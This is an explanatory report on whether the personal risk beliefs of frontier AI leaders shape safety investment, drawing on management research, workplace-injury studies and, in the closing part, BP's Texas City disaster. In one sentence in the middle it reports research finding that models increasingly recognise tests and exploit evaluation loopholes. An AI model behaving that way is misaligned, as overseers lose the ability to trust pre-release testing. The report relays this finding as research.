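# How leaders' personal risk beliefs shape safety investment at frontier AI developers

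## What links a leader's beliefs about risk to a company's safety work?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A small number of people run them, and several of those people have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. A leader's risk belief is what the leader actually thinks about how likely and how severe the harms are. It might be one of the main influences on how carefully the company works, or it might matter very little. Management researchers have debated since the 1980s how much the person at the top shapes what a company does, but they have mostly focused on strategy and profits rather than safety.

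Two chief executives could both tell interviewers that AI could escape human control, yet make different decisions about releasing a model. One might hold a finished model back for three months because the company's testers want more time, while the other might release on the planned date and publish the test results afterwards. Nobody could predict from the interviews which executive would delay. Real AI leaders have made similar public statements. In September 2026, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Two months later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reported a warning from Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, that humanity may lose control. An outsider could not work out from either statement how many weeks the company would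 hold back a model that worried its testers.

### Who runs the developers

Job titles are a rough guide to who makes decisions. Sam Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December 2026 (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*), but Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, now runs much of the company. Brockman took over the ChatGPT product business in July, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026). By late August, he was running daily operations while Altman kept the title, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman also called OpenAI's chief revenue officer that month to tell her that her time there was ending.

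Google DeepMind changed leaders more formally. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become the unit's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now leads Google DeepMind as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of both Google and Alphabet. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would be in charge of developing the Gemini models and of frontier research. In *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If so, anyone who compared only Hassabis's public remarks with DeepMind's conduct was overlooking Kavukcuoglu's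 influence.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive. Alexandr Wang joined in June 2025 as the company's first chief AI officer and leads its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's profile page *Alexandr Wang*. A January 2026 organisation chart by Mann and Huang, in *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, shows him reporting to Zuckerberg. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive. Elon Musk founded xAI and runs it as part of SpaceX, which absorbed it in February 2026.

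### From belief to harm avoided

A leader's fear of AI can reduce harm only through several steps. The leader holds a private belief and makes public statements that may not match it. The company allocates money, staff, computing power and time. Employees lower down do the daily work of testing and monitoring, and sometimes refuse to release a model. If all goes well, this work prevents some harm.

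A leader can change a budget without saying anything about risk, so public statements are not a necessary link in this chain. They still matter here because outsiders cannot see a leader's beliefs and have to use the statements as a proxy. A public promise can also have its own effects, because staff and journalists can quote it back to the person who made it.

Safety investment is whatever a company gives up to reduce harm, such as money for salaries, computing time or an earlier launch. Safety practice is what its staff then do. Hiring thirty specialists in biological weapons is an investment. If those specialists test every model before release, and their findings can stop a launch, the company has a practice. The outcome is an attack that never happens because a model refused to help with it, so nobody will record it.

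Any of the steps can fail. A leader's statements may not match his beliefs, because he may have reasons to sound more or less worried than he is. The wording can also be vague. A leader could call the risk "potentially catastrophic" whether he puts the chance at one in a hundred or one in four.

A leader who worries about risk may lack the authority to direct resources to safety. In an August message to staff, Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps towards artificial general intelligence right, and handed the daily running of DeepMind to someone else. His advice as a founder may still carry a lot of weight, but the person who most often speaks for a company about risk may not be the one who allocates its computing power. Even a leader with full authority may spend little on safety, for instance because they doubt that the money would make AI any safer.

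Delay is the hardest form of safety investment for outsiders to interpret. Nolan noted that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its original June launch target when Hassabis stepped down. He gave no safety reason for the delay and listed a string of departures from the Gemini team alongside it. A researcher who measured caution by counting late releases would have included this one.

Safety funding then has to change practice, and it doesn't always do so. A safety team can have a generous budget and still receive each model too late to test it properly, or report to a manager who is free to ignore the team. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A safety framework is a policy that ties dangerous capabilities in a developer's models to the safeguards it promises to apply.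 It is harder to establish whether a developer follows its framework, especially under pressure before a launch, than whether it has published one.

The last step, from safety practice to harm avoided, depends partly on things no leader controls. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company can therefore test diligently and still miss a dangerous capability. Harm may also come from a competitor's model, which one developer's precautions do little to prevent.

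What leaders say about risk can be only weakly correlated with how much harm their companies avoid, even when each step between the two is strong by the standards of social science. Suppose that a leader's statements correlate at 0.7 with the leader's real belief (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), belief at 0.7 with investment, investment at 0.7 with practice, and practice at 0.7 with harm avoided. If nothing else connects the stages, the correlation between statements and harm avoided is the product of the four, about 0.24. With only five companies to compare, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.88 before the usual statistical test separates it from chance. A study of frontier developers could therefore easily fail to detect an effect even if leaders' beliefs mattered a good deal, though it would have a better chance of detecting one on investment or practice than on outcomes.

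### Upper echelons theory and managerial discretion

The standard account of the early part of this chain is upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out in *Upper Echelons* (1984). It holds that a company's choices partly reflect the experience, values and perceptions of the people at the top. Many organisation theorists of the time thought that managers made little difference, because companies had too much inertia and their surroundings left them too few options. Hambrick and Mason based their argument on the limits of attention. A strategic situation contains far more information than anyone can take in, so managers see only part of it, notice only part of what they see, and interpret what they notice in the light of past experience. Managers therefore respond to the situation as they perceive it.

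Three chief executives with the same general opinion about AI risk could act differently when a test report shows that a model concealed a mistake from its users. One might never see the report because the summary goes to the head of product. Another might read it and take the concealment for an ordinary bug. A third might see an early sign of deception and ask to delay the launch.

Hambrick and Mason knew that few chief executives would agree to be examined by a psychologist, so they proposed that researchers use visible traits as proxies, such as age, education, career background and personal wealth. This made the theory testable, but a correlation between a manager's age and a company's research budget doesn't show what the manager was thinking. Leaders of AI developers talk about risk constantly, and their statements seem to be more direct evidence of their beliefs. These statements are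 also less reliable than a fact such as age, because leaders may tailor what they say in interviews to please an audience.

Hambrick and Mason expected the whole top team to predict a company's choices better than the chief executive alone. That seems right for a company like OpenAI, where Altman is chief executive but Brockman makes the daily decisions. In *Attention as the Mediator* (2006), a study of airlines after deregulation, Theresa Cho and Hambrick found that what managers paid attention to partly explained the link between their characteristics and how much strategy changed. A leader who sincerely believes in catastrophic risk but rarely thinks about it may therefore run a company much as someone without that belief would.

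A leader's beliefs can shape a company only if the leader has room to act. In *Managerial Discretion* (1987), Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein called this room discretion, and argued that it depends on the industry, the organisation, and the leader's own ability to see options that others miss. Their account reconciled the view that leaders matter with the view that they don't, since each could be right in different settings. A company should come to resemble its leader's beliefs when discretion is high, but when it is low, the board could replace the chief executive and see little change.

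Zuckerberg has a high degree of discretion. On a podcast in 2026, he and Wang described how one phone call grew into Meta Superintelligence Labs, a bet that Witman (2026) put at more than $100 billion in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Few executives could commit that much on their own judgement, and Zuckerberg can partly because he controls most of the shareholder votes. The head of a local gas utility has much less discretion. A regulator approves the prices, the pipes are already in the ground, and the law sets how often they must be inspected. A utility chief who worries about explosions will therefore run a rather similar inspection schedule to one who doesn't. In *Top-Management-Team Tenure and Organizational Outcomes* (1990), Finkelstein and Hambrick compared computer, chemical and natural-gas companies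 and found, as they expected, that the top team's characteristics showed more clearly in the strategies of computer firms than in those of gas distributors.

Frontier AI looks more like the computer industry than the gas industry, because its products change every few months and much of the safety work is still voluntary. Heavy pressure may also increase leaders' personal influence on decisions. Hambrick, Finkelstein and Ann Mooney argued in *Executive Job Demands* (2005) that leaders under such pressure have less time to analyse and fall back on habit and past experience. Owners limit this personal influence. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found a research company, Discovery Loop. He said in an interview cited by Nolan that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that don't serve the company's purest financial interests. Dean had spent 27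 years at Google, so his comment is decent evidence that shareholders narrow the choices of even very senior people, though he was also explaining his departure and had reason to present it favourably.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

If researchers found that developers with more worried leaders spend more on safety, the leaders' beliefs would be one of several explanations that fit the data.

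Cautious people may choose cautious companies, and leave when a company stops suiting them. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions multiple employees who publicly said they had resigned over Google's April deal to let the US military use its technology. If enough staff move for reasons like that, a company can end up full of careful people whose work depends little on the chief executive's opinions. Founders can go further and build a company that suits them. Dean's new firm, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. If it turns out to be unusually careful, it will be hard to tell how much of that comes from Dean's convictions and how much from the legal form, because both were there from the start.

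Boards and parent companies also pick leaders who suit plans they already have. In the message announcing Kavukcuoglu's promotion, Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work". If DeepMind releases models faster under Kavukcuoglu, that may be because Pichai chose someone who would work faster, rather than because of Kavukcuoglu's own view of risk.

Leaders' public statements can also serve a purpose beyond expressing their beliefs. A warning that superintelligence is arriving may be sincere, but it also suggests to investors that an enormous bet on it could pay off. OpenAI's investors, recruits, customers and regulators all hear the same interviews, and the company aims to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Parekh. Brockman's politics show how quickly a public position can change under pressure. Brockman and his wife had promised a total of $50 million to Leading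 the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. About a year later, after an intense backlash, Brockman was backing away from it, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Perhaps Brockman's view of regulation changed, but the backlash alone would be enough to explain the retreat. A researcher who coded public positions as beliefs would have recorded a change of belief either way.

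Finally, competition or law may set safety spending regardless of the leader's beliefs. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind has reason to cut testing time under almost any chief executive. Pressure can also increase safety work. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law. The 12 companies with new or updated frameworks in 2025 surely did not all have equally worried leaders, so expected laws and the example of competitors seem a more likely common cause than similar private beliefs.

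The best way to separate these explanations would be to watch a company change leaders while its board, its competitors and the law stayed the same. The handover at Google DeepMind is hard to interpret in this way because Kavukcuoglu was apparently making the daily decisions before August, Pichai was above both leaders throughout, and Google was trying to catch up with its rivals at the time. A change in DeepMind's safety work after the handover could have come from Kavukcuoglu's earlier decisions, from Pichai or from competition, and a lack of change could be because the same person was still in charge.

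## How much do chief executives change what companies do, and how safe they are?

A single change of leader, like the one at Google DeepMind, comes with too many other changes to show much about the leader's own effect. Economists and management researchers have instead compared large numbers of companies, mostly to see whether chief executives affect investment, borrowing and profits. A smaller, more recent group of studies looks at workplace injuries. None of this research was about frontier AI developers, so anything it implies about them is inference from other industries.

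### Following managers from job to job

When a company borrows heavily under a certain finance chief, the finance chief may like debt, or the company may always have borrowed heavily. If the finance chief changes jobs, and borrowing then falls at the old company and rises at the new one, that is some evidence that the finance chief's own habits were the cause.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, applied this idea to large US companies between 1969 and 1999. They found slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies, about 600 companies in all. For every company and year, they split a policy such as capital spending into parts:

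*policy = the company's usual level + the general level that year + the effect of the company's size, cash flow and so on + the manager's effect + an unexplained remainder*

The manager's effect is the pattern that appears at both companies where the same person worked. Bertrand and Schoar found that adding managers to the equation raised the share of variation it accounts for by a little over four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. It was about five points for capital spending, out of a possible nine, because the company's own history and circumstances already accounted for 91% of the variation.

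The gaps between individual managers are wide, even if four points sounds small. The average company in the sample made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager a quarter of the way up the ranking lowered that number by 0.49, and one three-quarters of the way up raised it by 0.44. The same company would buy another firm about once every five years under the first manager and more than once a year under the second.

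Boards may have already decided on a change and hired a manager to match. To check, Bertrand and Schoar repeated their analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier. A manager's record at the first company then predicted almost nothing at the second, so the changes came after the manager arrived. This makes it less likely that the changes were already under way, but a board that wants acquisitions can also hire a known acquirer and wait for them to start. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that companies don't pick executives at random, and said they were not trying to estimate a causal effect.

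The method also cannot separate a manager's habits from the company's when the manager never leaves. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has only ever run Meta.

Other researchers have looked for the effects of particular traits. *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Strategic Actions and Firm Performance?* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2016) pooled 308 studies that tested upper echelons theory. Chief executives' time in the job, education, career experience and opinion of themselves all correlated with the strategic actions their companies took, and those actions correlated with later performance. These results make it hard to argue that leaders' characteristics are irrelevant, but they don't show that the characteristics caused the actions, since boards may have hired these leaders to suit existing plans.

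### How much of the effect is luck?

Profits are harder to trace to a leader than policies are, because so much else affects them. Researchers usually divide the variation in return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) among the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. In 2014, Markus Fitza did this for the 1,500 largest US companies from 1993 to 2012 and attributed 17.7% of the variation to chief executives (Carrier Management, 2015). When Fitza repeated the calculation with random numbers in place of the real profits, chief executives still appeared to account for 13.3% of the variation, although they could not have influenced it. After Fitza subtracted this illusory effect and a margin for error, only 3.9% remained.

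The same illusion would appear if companies set their profits by rolling a die. A chief executive who stayed for a hundred years would average close to 3.5, but one who stayed for three might roll a 5, a 6 and a 4, and the method would attribute the average of 5 to that executive. The illusion grows with the number of executives relative to the number of company-years. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, rebuilt Fitza's sample with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years. One executive per company serves as the baseline, which leaves 2,228 whose averages can pick up noise. Dividing 2,228 by the number of company-years gives about 11%, which matches the 11.0% Quigley and Graffin got from their own random numbers.

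Quigley and Graffin argued that Fitza had corrected for this in the wrong way. By adjusted R², a standard measure of fit that penalises an equation for every extra term, chief executives accounted for 13.0% of the variation in real profits and none of the variation in random ones. They also tried a multilevel model, which allows for executives belonging to companies and companies to industries. It gave 21.8% for real profits and 0.1% for random ones.

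That is a good answer to the random-number test. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, most of the effect is still luck. This has some merit, because luck can persist from year to year. A mining company that hits a rich seam may have several good years, and whoever is in charge at the time will look talented. Neither of Quigley and Graffin's corrections would remove that kind of luck.

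Leaders could matter even if Fitza's low figure is right. In Quigley and Graffin's data, chief executives account for 21.8% of the variation in return on assets, which averaged 4.6%. At that share, a chief executive one standard deviation better than average adds about 3.7 percentage points. If the true share were 3.9%, the same executive would add about 1.6 points, or a third of the average company's return.

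Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, used a different technique and found a much larger effect than the usual estimate. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the share of variation in performance associated with the chief executive had risen over six decades. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017, and found that the other managers also matter, but less. This is compatible with Hambrick and Mason's view that the whole team predicts more than the chief executive alone, though it suggests that the chief executive has more influence than other members of the team.

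### Changes of leader that the board did not choose

The strongest evidence against the idea that chief executives impose personal styles comes from departures that the board did not arrange, such as deaths. If leaders do impose their own styles, company policies should change more than usual after a new one arrives, in whichever direction the new leader prefers. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied a large panel of US companies and found no unusual changes after departures of this sort. They did find unusually large policy changes after departures related to the company's own circumstances, and the changes were larger where the board probably had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this to mean that leaders do affect company policies, but in ways the board expects when it hires them.

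Fee, Hadlock and Pierce also found that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar. They argued that the standard statistical test for such styles is unsuitable. An earlier version of their paper, from 2011, had the blunter title *Managers Who Lack Style*.

Leaders may still matter even if little changes at a company after one dies suddenly. The board may well have promoted a deputy who already shared the old plans, and a very different successor might have changed a lot. Fee and colleagues show that a company's behaviour under a new leader depends heavily on what the board was looking for. If the same is true of safety, some of the credit for a cautious chief executive's record belongs to the board. Founders are a partial exception, because often no board chose them.

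### Measuring overconfidence from share options

A leader who underrates danger is a more specific concern than one with a distinctive management style. Finance researchers have no direct record of how executives judge danger, but they have records of executives' share options. In 2005, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate proposed that these records could reveal overconfidence.

An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive has 100,000 options to buy shares at $10, can already use them, and the shares now trade at $40. Buying and immediately selling the shares would bring in $30 on each, or $3 million, but that gain would disappear if the share price fell back to $10. The executive's salary, reputation and next job already depend on the company, so a prudent executive would take the money and invest it elsewhere. One who keeps the options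 anyway is betting that the shares will rise further.

Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, score this choice by dividing the gain per option by the share price, which here gives 30/40, or 0.75. In one version of the measure, a chief executive who scores at least 0.67 on two or more occasions is permanently classed as overconfident from the first occasion. A colleague with options to buy at $30 would score only 0.25, however long they held them.

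The score depends on the share price as well as on the executive. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the average fell from 0.33 in 2007 to 0.17 in 2008. Some executives may have become less confident during the financial crisis, but falling share prices would have lowered the scores anyway. For the same reason, the measure tends to identify leaders of companies whose shares have done well. Executives may also hold options for tax reasons, or because selling would look bad.

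Banerjee and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with a second measure. For each chief executive, they counted the newspaper articles that used words like "confident" and "optimistic", and subtracted the number that used words like "cautious". The direction of their results stayed the same.

Neither measure captures what an executive believes about accidents. The head of an oil company could expect the share price to double and also expect a refinery fire within ten years. Some evidence suggests that confidence about one kind of risk extends to others. *Overconfident bosses don't just look bad, they're worse for society* (World Economic Forum, 2016) reports that overconfident chief executives invest less in social responsibility, and cites evidence that they also buy less insurance. But an AI developer's chief executive could easily be both confident in the company and afraid of the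 technology. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy has reason to keep every share, and may think the technology dangerous because it is so powerful. The option measure would label that person overconfident, though it can't be applied to anyone at OpenAI, whose shares do not yet trade publicly.

### Do overconfident leaders have more accidents?

Two groups of researchers have studied the link between chief executives' overconfidence and safety, and they reached opposite conclusions. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023), in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives. Further analysis pointed to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture as the reasons. The gap was wider at companies that concentrated decisions at headquarters and at those with high staff turnover. This is roughly what one would expect,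 since a leader who thinks an ambitious target is easy will set it, and tired or inexperienced people are more likely to get hurt trying to meet it.

Banerjee and colleagues found fewer accidents at companies with overconfident leaders. They compared companies within the same industry and year, using 20,705 company-years of data from US companies between 1994 and 2015. Overconfident executives tend to overestimate what an investment will earn, so they spend more on research and equipment. This spending may make workers safer, because new machines break down less often than old ones and usually come with better safety features.

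Banerjee and colleagues' results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, which depends heavily on the model used. Their main estimate is that companies with overconfident leaders have about 2.4% fewer accidents, or 4.4% fewer in accident-prone industries, with no significant difference in other industries. But because most companies have no accidents in most years, the equation behind the main estimate adds one to every accident count before taking logarithms, and a 2.4% fall in "accidents plus one" isn't the same as a 2.4% fall in accidents. A model designed for counts gave a coefficient of −0.81, or about 55% fewer accidents. Both the main estimate and the count model's result are statistically significant.

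The explanation about new equipment also has a weakness. Tests by Banerjee and colleagues suggested that investment accounts for part of the link between confidence and accidents. Yet in their main results, companies that spent more on plant and equipment relative to sales had more accidents, perhaps only because they own more machinery that can go wrong. Companies that spent more on research had fewer accidents, but Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to such companies owning less plant.

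They also found that accidents fell by about 6% when an overconfident chief executive replaced one who was not. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different companies, but Fee and colleagues' warning still applies. A board that has already decided to expand and modernise might choose a confident leader to do it, and the company would then have installed the new machines under anyone who carried out the plan.

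The two groups may have been counting different things. *Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025) used federal injury records, in which the average company had 5.6 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. At that rate, a company with 10,000 full-time workers would record more than 500 a year. The average company in Banerjee and colleagues' data had fewer than 0.3 accidents a year. Banerjee and colleagues attribute their figures to "the right to knowledge act", which suggests that they used disclosures about hazardous incidents rather than records of every minor injury.

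If so, both findings could be right. A confident leader might replace an old boiler and then run the factory at full speed, which would lead to fewer explosions but more back injuries. An AI leader with the same temperament might buy excellent monitoring tools but halve the time for testing, though nobody has measured this. Researchers could test whether both findings are right by comparing injury rates and accident counts at the same companies, using one measure of leaders' confidence.

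For now, Chen and colleagues' result seems the more reliable guide to everyday injuries, because these injuries are common enough to measure well and workload is a plausible cause. Rare, large accidents are closer to what worries people about AI, but the data on them are sparse and the explanation is uncertain. It would be rash to tell a board that an overconfident leader makes such accidents more or less likely.

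### Other traits that go with fewer injuries

Psychologists distinguish prevention-focused people, who mainly try to avoid losses, from promotion-focused people, who mainly pursue gains. In *Better safe than sorry*, Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024) studied S&P 500 companies using injury data for 2002 to 2011 from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Companies with prevention-focused chief executives had fewer injuries. Qian and colleagues' explanation is that promotion-focused leaders impose more aggressive workloads.

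Of the traits in this literature, prevention focus seems closest to a risk belief, but it still differs from one. A person can hate losses without expecting any, and the loss they fear most may be financial. The benefit of prevention focus shrank after stock analysts downgraded a company, apparently because prevention-focused leaders then worried more about letting shareholders down. A prevention-focused AI executive could likewise be more afraid of falling behind a competitor than of releasing a dangerous model.

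Zhang and colleagues looked at career experience instead. They scored chief executives on how many positions, companies and industries they had worked in, whether they had been a chief executive before, and whether they had worked for a conglomerate. Those who scored above the median in a given year counted as generalists. The sample covered 64,530 workplace-years at S&P 1500 companies from 2002 to 2011. OSHA's injury rate is the number of injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The average rate was 7.7, and workplaces under generalists had a rate 0.98 lower, a difference of 12.72%.

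The sample is less informative than its size suggests. It contains only 4,969 company-years, so on average about 13 workplaces share a chief executive in a given year and aren't independent evidence about that person. The result still held when Zhang and colleagues averaged the workplaces within each company. They also compared injuries before and after changes of chief executive, but matching left them with only 24 pairs of companies for changes in one direction and 33 in the other. They mention Elon Musk as a well-known generalist whose company SpaceX has faced scrutiny over its safety record. His case doesn't refute the average result, but we can infer little about any one leader from an average.

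The largest reported effect involves childhood exposure to natural disasters. In *CEOs who experience natural disasters are more likely to lead safer workplaces*, Magnan, Qiu and Wang (2026) describe their study of more than 500 chief executives of large US corporations between 2002 and 2011. According to the version in Claims Journal, they identified where each executive had lived between the ages of five and 15 and matched those places to county records of floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. They counted executives in the top tenth for economic damage as having had an early traumatic experience. These executives' companies had about 24% fewer injuries than comparable ones.

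A tenth of 500 is only about 50 people, so a few unusually safe companies could account for much of that 24%. Executives didn't choose where they grew up, which makes this trait less vulnerable than most to the objection that leader and company were both cautious from the start. But boards chose these executives, and careful companies may have preferred them. Magnan and colleagues think that surviving a disaster fosters empathy and responsibility towards others. They report that a general dislike of risk did not explain the result, and that these leaders' companies invested more in health and safety programmes and eased excessive workloads. If they are right, a leader's concern for the people who would get hurt may affect safety separately from how likely the leader thinks the harm is.

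Earlier research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a leader who doesn't care about workers may still protect them if an accident would be expensive enough for the leader. Chief executives whom observers perceive as greedy tend to run safer workplaces, possibly because accidents would hurt their finances and reputation. Executives whom the company owes money, such as deferred pay, also have a financial reason to prioritise safety, while some share-based incentives may encourage safety violations.

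The studies of prevention focus, generalists and childhood disasters all cover the same years and appear to use the same federal injury records. This calls for caution, because researchers who test enough traits against one set of injuries will find some that correlate by chance. The traits may also overlap, and an executive who is both a generalist and prevention-focused counts as evidence for both theories. The injury records end in 2011, four years before OpenAI was founded.

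### Unions, boards and the leader's room to act

Three groups of researchers disagree about which leaders are safe, but all found that a leader's personality mattered less when workers had more power. Chen and colleagues found that overconfident leaders did less harm where unions were stronger, while Banerjee and colleagues found that such leaders did less good where unions were stronger. Magnan and colleagues found that a leader's childhood experience of disaster made more difference in industries with weak unions.

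Banerjee and colleagues found that, on their measure, companies in heavily unionised industries and states had about 4% fewer accidents. Elsewhere, companies with overconfident leaders had between 2% and 3% fewer, but this benefit disappeared where unions were strong. Labour law seems to work similarly. Companies with overconfident leaders had fewer accidents in states with weaker laws, but in states with strict laws these leaders had no detectable effect. A likely reason is that strict rules make every company spend on safety, which leaves the chief executive less to decide.

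Boards also affect how much a chief executive influences safety. Effective corporate governance weakened the link that Chen and colleagues found between chief executives' overconfidence and injuries. Magnan and colleagues found that chief executives who had survived childhood disasters reduced injuries most when they had more power relative to their boards. Both findings fit Hambrick and Finkelstein's account of managerial discretion. Because a chief executive's extra influence can be good or bad for safety, weakening a board to free a careful one could also give a less careful successor the same freedom.

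Companies also can't count on boards to avoid overconfident candidates. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) pooled earlier studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives tend to perform better. Some of that link may be circular, since a rising share price raises an executive's score on the option-based measure of overconfidence. But a board that looks mainly at performance could easily end up favouring overconfident candidates.

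Legal duties can reduce injuries without any change of leader. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2024), in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, studied a 2009 ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court that made executives more accountable even if they did not sit on the board. Injury rates then fell at workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware, compared with similar workplaces of companies incorporated elsewhere. The ruling presumably did little to change executives' personalities. Because it applied regardless of how careful a company's leaders were, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the correlations with leaders' traits.

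### From the top team to the front line

Chief executives rarely stop accidents in person. In *Safety in the C-Suite* (2016), Sean Tucker, Babatunde Ogunfowora and Dayle Ehr studied how a chief executive's influence on safety spreads through an organisation. They collected data from 54 organisations with between 15 and 3,085 employees. Of these organisations, 43% were in the public sector and 20% in manufacturing. The participants were 229 members of top management teams, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 employees, according to *New Research* (Tucker and Germain, 2017).

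The chief executive's direct influence was mostly on the other senior managers, who tended to put safety first when the chief executive did. Lower managers and supervisors then learned from how the senior managers behaved. Tucker told ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries* that the effect "cascades down to the frontlines". Where this produced a strong safety climate, meaning a shared perception among employees that management gives safety high priority, front-line workers had fewer injuries.

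The study was observational, so some of the influence could run the other way. People at a workplace with few injuries may give their managers more credit for safety than they deserve. Fifty-four organisations is also a small sample for tracing an effect through several levels, even with thousands of participants. Still, this is the only one of these studies that examines what happens inside the organisation, and its account is more believable than a direct effect of a chief executive's temperament on a machine operator.

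The study is also useful because it concerns what chief executives do about safety, which staff can observe, rather than what they privately believe. Tucker and Germain turned the research into questions for chief executives about whether they consider safety when setting production speed, consider safety records when promoting people, and give safety staff the power they need. An AI developer's employees could answer close equivalents of all three. At OpenAI, the answers would have to cover Greg Brockman and the managers who set launch dates as well as Sam Altman.

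## What part did leaders play in disasters in chemicals, mining and aviation?

The injury records behind the studies of chief executives cover thousands of workplaces but very few explosions or plane crashes. Most of the evidence about leaders' part in large accidents comes from the investigations that followed. Investigators can read old emails and question executives under oath, so they often learn what a leader knew and when. They have much more trouble showing that a different leader would have prevented the accident.

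### Safety culture and safety climate

Accident investigators usually write about safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people put safety first when it conflicts with other goals. The term spread after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. Psychologists more often study safety climate, because they can measure it with a survey. Dov Zohar introduced the concept in 1980 after questioning workers at 20 Israeli factories. Typical survey questions are whether managers act on reported hazards and whether workers feel pressure to take shortcuts when they fall behind.

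*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of what predicts safe behaviour and accidents. Teams and sites with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 when researchers averaged the answers of the whole group. For individual workers the correlation was only −0.14, probably because whether one person gets hurt is mostly luck, and averaging over a group removes some of it. General leadership quality, as opposed to anything specific to safety, had a correlation of −0.16 with accidents.

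A correlation of −0.39 corresponds to about 15% of the variation in groups' accident records, which is respectable for a survey. But it comes from only 421 groups and, as with Tucker's study of chief executives, injuries probably also affect what people think of their managers. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards, and found that injuries predicted a site's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. The belief that management is committed to safety predicted injuries more robustly than any other part of safety climate.

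Injury records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of US workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or losing a bonus. Nearly all of this research concerns everyday injuries, but the worst accident at BP happened at a refinery that had few everyday injuries.

### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the liquid was 158 feet deep at 1:04 p.m., but the control-room display showed 7.9 feet. Liquid then overflowed into a drum that vented to the open air, shot out of the drum's stack and formed a vapour cloud. The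 cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m., probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum, and injured 180 other people.

The operators made mistakes, but they had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight. In 2002, its engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns escaping gas safely, but BP chose a cheaper option.

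Many of these cost cuts originated far from Texas. Capital spending at the Texas City refinery fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco. After BP and Amoco merged, BP's chief executive, John Browne, set a target in 1999 of cutting cash costs by at least 25%. The head of another BP refinery thought this was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to meeting the target. BP's refining leadership asked for another 25% cut for 2005. The head of Texas City objected, but got less than half of the cut reversed.

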